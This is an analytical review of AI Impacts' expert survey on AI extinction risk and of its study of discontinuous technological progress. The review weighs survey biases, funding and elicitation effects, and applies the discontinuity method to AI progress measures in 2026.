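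Grace's check rules out non-response bias caused by enthusiasts rushing to take part, but sceptics may still have stayed away. People who find the topic silly have probably spent little time on it, so if they declined the survey, they would be missing from the subgroup the check relies on. The vague invitation makes this less likely, but Grace concedes that some people recognise the survey and avoid it because of their opinions.

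A modest difference in willingness to answer could change the median. If 40% of respondents had put the risk below 5%, and people with that view were less than two-thirds as likely to answer as everyone else, the true median would be below 5%. Gaps of about this size do occur between some groups. Women, for example, answered at about 66% of the average rate. There is no direct evidence of such a gap between worried and unworried researchers, and the bias could run the other way, because people who had studied in Asia answered less often and gave higher risk estimates.

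The finding that concern is widespread is more robust to non-response bias than the exact median. If the 38% who gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to answer as the rest, about 23% of all the researchers invited would hold that view. Grace suggests offering some people much more than $50 to respond and measuring how the answers change, which would test for this bias better than any further analysis of the existing data.

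Grace's subgroup result also raises a problem for the 5% median, which is less of an expert judgment the more it reflects people who have hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that many had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety.

### Who paid

Scientific American also discussed the survey's funding from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Some researchers suspected that donors who worry about extinction had influenced how AI Impacts framed the questions. Grace replied that money for this work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone, and that much of the survey's funding went on payments meant to reduce bias.

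The first part of that answer is weak, because money may be easy to find because several rich donors share an interest in the subject. But the dates of the grants are strong evidence against the idea that Open Philanthropy's money produced the 5% result. The median was already 5% in the 2016 survey, before the first grant, and it stayed there as the funding grew.

Funders more plausibly influence which surveys exist. A donor worried about extinction will pay for a survey with questions about extinction, which will then lead to headlines about extinction even if the researchers are scrupulous. Grace thinks at least one survey should include such questions. That is reasonable, although it implies that the choice of subject reflects particular priorities.

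### What "5%" means

The meaning of such numbers became a public issue in September 2026, when a resignation post by Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described people panicking online as they learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more.

Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) at the Forecasting Research Institute give the strongest reason to doubt that such percentages measure a settled belief. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced their main study, a 2022 tournament for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They also surveyed college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

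The researchers then asked people from the same sample again, this time to give each risk as "1 in X". They first gave examples of events with known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both nearly six orders of magnitude lower than the first answers.

Grace gives several reasons not to apply this to AI researchers. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant a tiny number. Grace knows of only one study that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate. The examples of very rare events may have pulled the answers down, just as a percentage scale may pull them up.

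The argument about typing 0 or 1 works only if respondents have a definite number in mind and struggle to express it, but the experiment suggests that many people have no number until a question prompts one. Grace's better reply is that respondents who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher answers than those who haven't. If the percentages were just an artefact of inexperience, more thought should bring them down. This evidence is imperfect, because people who decide early that the risk is negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it.

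In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". AI Impacts could cheaply learn more about this by randomly assigning researchers to answer with either a percentage or "1 in X", with and without the examples. Until someone does this, the 5% median supports the claim that many AI researchers don't dismiss the possibility of extinction, but it can't support a calculation that depends on the risk being 5% rather than 0.5%.

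### A survey that asked about worries instead

In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues criticise the AI Impacts survey for treating researchers as people with special access to the future. They argue that asking for probabilities hides the diversity and uncertainty of opinion and leaves no room for other concerns. Their team at University College London instead asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words.

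| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | The one thing that worries you most |
| Population | Authors at six leading AI venues in 2022 | Authors of AI-related preprints, 2020 to early 2024 |
| Invited | 18,459 (working addresses) | 99,516 |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 (15%) | 4,260 (4.3%) |
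| Result | Medians of 5% and 10% | 3.4% named existential risk |

Only 3.4% named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). The population surveyed was broader than AI Impacts' because it included social scientists and people who apply AI in other fields.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. Grace puts the rate at 4%, which is the fairer comparison with AI Impacts' 15%. Grace also objects that the team excluded 20% of the completed surveys, but it did so only because those respondents had not ticked "yes" on the consent form. The low response rate is a bigger problem. The team did not pay respondents and got less than a third of AI Impacts' response rate, so its survey is at least as exposed to non-response bias as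 the one the team criticises.

The two results are compatible. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Questions about top concerns also produce low shares for almost everything. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose three areas of concern, and even the most popular, weapons and cyberattacks, got 26.8%. A share of 3.4% is unremarkable when respondents make a single choice from about fifty categories.

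Karanam, a member of the London team, nevertheless answers the headline question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the survey asked researchers for their greatest worry and so cannot show how many are concerned about existential risk to a lesser degree. It does show how rarely extinction comes to mind without a prompt. Even among researchers who think artificial general intelligence is inevitable, only 5% raised existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. For a funder wondering whether AI researchers will take up safety work on their own, this is more informative than the 5% median.

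## The investigation of discontinuous progress

AI Impacts' other well-known project is a search through the history of technology for sudden jumps. If ships, bridges, explosives and medicines have hardly ever jumped far ahead of their earlier trends, it would take a strong argument to show that AI will. If such jumps have been common, a funder should prepare for the possibility of one in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) adds that the answer affects which questions are worth studying. Extending current trends to find a date for human-level AI makes sense if progress is fairly smooth, but research on preparation and warning signs is more useful if it isn't.

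The team first published the project page in February 2015, well before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and announced the main findings in April 2020.

### Measuring a jump

The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed discontinuously. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they asked on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty on their website and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. For each case they investigated, they looked for a measure with historical data. Progress in cotton gins, for example, could be measured by the cotton cleaned per worker per day or the cost of cleaning it, and the choice often depended on which figures they could find. They avoided measures that nobody is trying to improve, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

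AI Impacts then decided what the trend had been before each new record, assuming a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly followed another shape. It measured the size of a jump as the number of years the old trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that actually passed. It counts a jump of more than ten years as a discontinuity and one of more than a hundred as a large discontinuity.

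The same two data points can give a large discontinuity or a minor one, depending on the curve a researcher draws through the earlier data. Suppose a record stands at 100 and reaches 400 five years later. If the past trend was 2 units a year, the gain of 300 units equals 150 years of progress, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 145 years. If the record had been doubling every ten years, the same gain is two doublings, or 20 years of progress, and the jump is 15 years.

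A researcher judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to be a definite departure from it. This subjective judgment removed most of the candidates.

Two other rules affect how the method treats AI. Catching up after a standstill doesn't count, so a technology that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once scores zero. When progress seems to have moved to a faster rate, the researchers start a new trend at the third fast point, so a lasting speed-up soon stops registering as a series of jumps.

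### The jumps they found

AI Impacts first reported 37 trends and now counts 38, from about 21 areas of technology.

| Kind of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| More than ten years | 88 | 20 |
| More than a hundred years | 39 | 15 |
| Robust, more than ten years | 20 | 16 |
| Robust, more than a hundred years | 14 | 12 |

Ten events produced the 14 jumps in the last row, since one event can affect several trends. Another five events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, produced robust jumps of 10 to 100 years.

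Nuclear weapons made one of the biggest jumps. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in the speed of sending a short message across the Atlantic. Ships took more than a week to carry one. But the cable needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also failed after about a month.

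In 1919, two British airmen made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in a modified bomber. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners, which put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aircraft speed and range had both been improving steadily, but the gains in speed did not affect the Atlantic record until an aircraft could fly far enough to cross, so the record jumped suddenly.

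Some famous inventions produced no such jump. Penicillin, for example, did not put the decline in American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of its previous trend. Deaths began falling most steeply slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using penicillin widely, and the drug it replaced was already effective, though very unpleasant to take.

AlexNet, the neural network that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and helped start the current AI boom, was also less than ten years ahead of its trend. That result is weak evidence, because the trend consisted of two years of contest data. Computer chess has a much longer record, from 1984 to 2018, and it contains no ten-year jump either.

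### How often, and under what conditions

On average, a trend had a 0.1% chance per year of a robust jump of more than a century's progress, or about a 3% chance over thirty years. These jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in an average trend. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than expected, though still not very common.

Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, while trends in measures closer to a product's main purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker, averaged 0.3. One likely reason for the difference is that a single rich or stubborn person can build an enormous ship whether or not anyone needs it. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years. For AI, this suggests that jumps are more likely in a narrow skill than in the overall value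 of the work AI can do.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts by 140 years' worth of progress. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. AI Impacts treats this link as a quick observation that needs checking, but it may be the project's most useful finding for planning, because it means a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon.

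### Objections to the method

The sample is biased because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts acknowledges this and describes its rates as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. The bias is less of a problem for the argument that jumps are rare, because a fair sample should contain even fewer. But the rates could also be too low, because the team studied some trends for only part of their history, and the yearly averages include long ancient periods with few data points, in which a jump could easily be missed.

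The method also needs at least two earlier data points, so a technology that does something entirely new has no trend to depart from. AI Impacts replies that if the new thing is important, some broader measure should jump too. For example, a machine with a revolutionary new ability should suddenly be better at making money. This is plausible, but it works only if someone was already measuring the right broad quantity.

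The choice of measure matters even more, and nuclear weapons are the standard example. They were thousands of years ahead of the previous trend in power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear progress in cost, although the evidence is weak. Anyone can therefore make history look smooth by picking cost or abrupt by picking weight. Critics add that power per unit of weight changed the world because it let one aircraft destroy a city. They say a physicist could have foreseen the jump from the masses of atoms, though a trend line through chemical explosives would not have shown it.

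The choice of curve can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warship sizes had been following a curve closer to a hyperbola, which rises ever more steeply towards a fixed date. The ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve.

These examples show that no single figure can be treated as a fact about a technology. They weaken the overall result less, because the robustness test removed many of the doubtful cases and nuclear weapons are still among the ten largest events. Nuclear weapons were unusual in that they used a newly discovered source of energy and governments spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) on them soon after scientists realised they were possible. They also required a critical mass of material, below which no chain reaction occurs. Spending on AI is also enormous, but people disagree about whether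 AI has a comparable threshold.

A more basic objection is that the history of ships and explosives is no guide to a technology that could do its own research. AI Impacts uses the historical rate of discontinuities only as a starting point, to be adjusted for what is known about AI. That is reasonable, but the resulting estimate then depends mostly on arguments about AI itself.

### The argument over sudden or gradual AI

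*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018) reviews eleven reasons to expect a jump in progress around the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. AI Impacts found none of them convincing but called the question open.

One of the eleven arguments comes from evolution. Humans are far more successful than other apes, although their lineages split recently in evolutionary terms, so a small improvement in a mind might have enormous effects. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, so the sudden appearance of these abilities doesn't show what will happen when developers pursue them directly. Humans may also owe much of their success to language and shared knowledge rather than to individual intelligence.

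Another argument for expecting discontinuous progress is that a small technical gain could cross a threshold and make a technology far more valuable. AI Impacts responds with the hypothetical example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres a second. Manufacturers who can see the threshold will spend heavily to reach it early, so the first such gun will be very expensive. Bullet speed may therefore jump without a jump in value for money. This response works only if developers know where the threshold is.

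The best-known argument for discontinuous progress in AI is that AI will speed up AI research, which will produce better AI, and so on. AI Impacts replied that such feedback loops are common and very rarely come to dominate. It added that this process would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last. The historical count of discontinuities therefore provides little evidence about this scenario, which is the one that worries many people most.

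AI Impacts did not fully update this article to match its later findings. In 2018, the team had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and described the base rate as "extremely low". By April 2020, it had found 63 events that caused jumps of that size. The article, last updated in May 2020, still uses that phrase. The phrase is defensible as a description of the rate per year, but much less so for a sample in which about a third of the trends had a robust jump of more than a century.

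Paul Christiano, who co-founded AI Impacts, is the best-known advocate of the gradual view. In a written debate in 2021, he argued that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work, especially in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors, where many people are already looking for improvements. His opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI, which handles AI Impacts' money. Yudkowsky thinks a few insights could take AI from modest to overwhelming ability. He objected that Christiano's view allows for an important secret only where the industry is tiny and the invention is nearly worthless at first.

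The historical cases partly support both Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's view predicts that jumps will cluster in measures few people are trying hard to improve, which fits the finding that jumps were more common in product features than in measures of a product's main purpose. Nuclear weapons fit Yudkowsky's view better, since some of the world's best scientists worked on them with a huge budget and progress was still abrupt.

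The investigation probably clarified the debate more than it settled it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, a forum essay that builds on both Christiano's and AI Impacts' work, distinguishes a discontinuous rise in AI's abilities from one that is continuous but very fast. According to the essay, AI safety researchers had become less confident only about a discontinuity and had kept their basic assumptions. A continuous rise could still be too fast for governments to keep up with.

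### Applying the definition to AI in 2026

Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it does so. In November 2026, OpenAI published Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain analysed these figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Ajeya Cotra had earlier co-investigated Open Philanthropy's 2020 grant to AI Impacts.

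By AI Impacts' definition, this is a faster rate of progress, not a jump. Between February and late November, the new rate would reduce loss by about 0.12, which would have taken between five and six years at the old rate. That puts the models between four and five years ahead of the old trend, less than half the ten-year minimum for a jump, and the lead built up over several releases. But the minimum suits bridges better than AI, because a four-year lead could be decisive in an industry where companies release new models every few months.

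A faster rate may also matter more than a single jump, because after a jump progress can return to its old pace, giving people time to adjust. If the faster rate continued, each year would bring as much progress as seven years did before.

It is unclear whether the recent fall will continue. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, and suggests that it then fixed the problem and applied the research from those years all at once. If so, the stall made the old trend look too slow, and part of the recent fall is the kind of catching up that AI Impacts' rules exclude.

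Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. Loss is therefore a poor guide to when AI's abilities changed.

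Broader measures show a smaller and earlier change, again in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index combining many tests rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had before. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures, all but a coding test that allows only five attempts.

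The clearest claim of a jump concerns Anthropic's Mythos models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's progress and found that the points fit quite well with a jump when Mythos appeared, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR interpreted the data as a faster rate of progress and had argued against a jump alone. The graph includes so few models that it is hard to distinguish a jump from a change in slope.

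*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large study of ordinary work that Open Philanthropy partly funded, found no sign of abruptness, but it used the word differently. It tested whether AI masters tasks of one length after another, failing at nearly all longer ones until a better model arrives. If so, even steady progress would feel sudden to the people whose tasks come next. Experienced workers made more than 60,000 assessments of how 41 language models handled over 6,000 kinds of text-based task. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

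They found that success fell much more gradually as tasks got longer. From an average success rate of 60%, models were only about 6.6 percentage points less likely to succeed at a task that took a person ten times as long. Newer models improved on short and long tasks by similar amounts. On tasks of about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

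This is good evidence that gains are spread widely across office work, which gives workers and governments some warning. It is weaker evidence about jumps over time, because the data cover little more than a year, which is too short to establish a trend that a new model could break. The data also end several months before OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.
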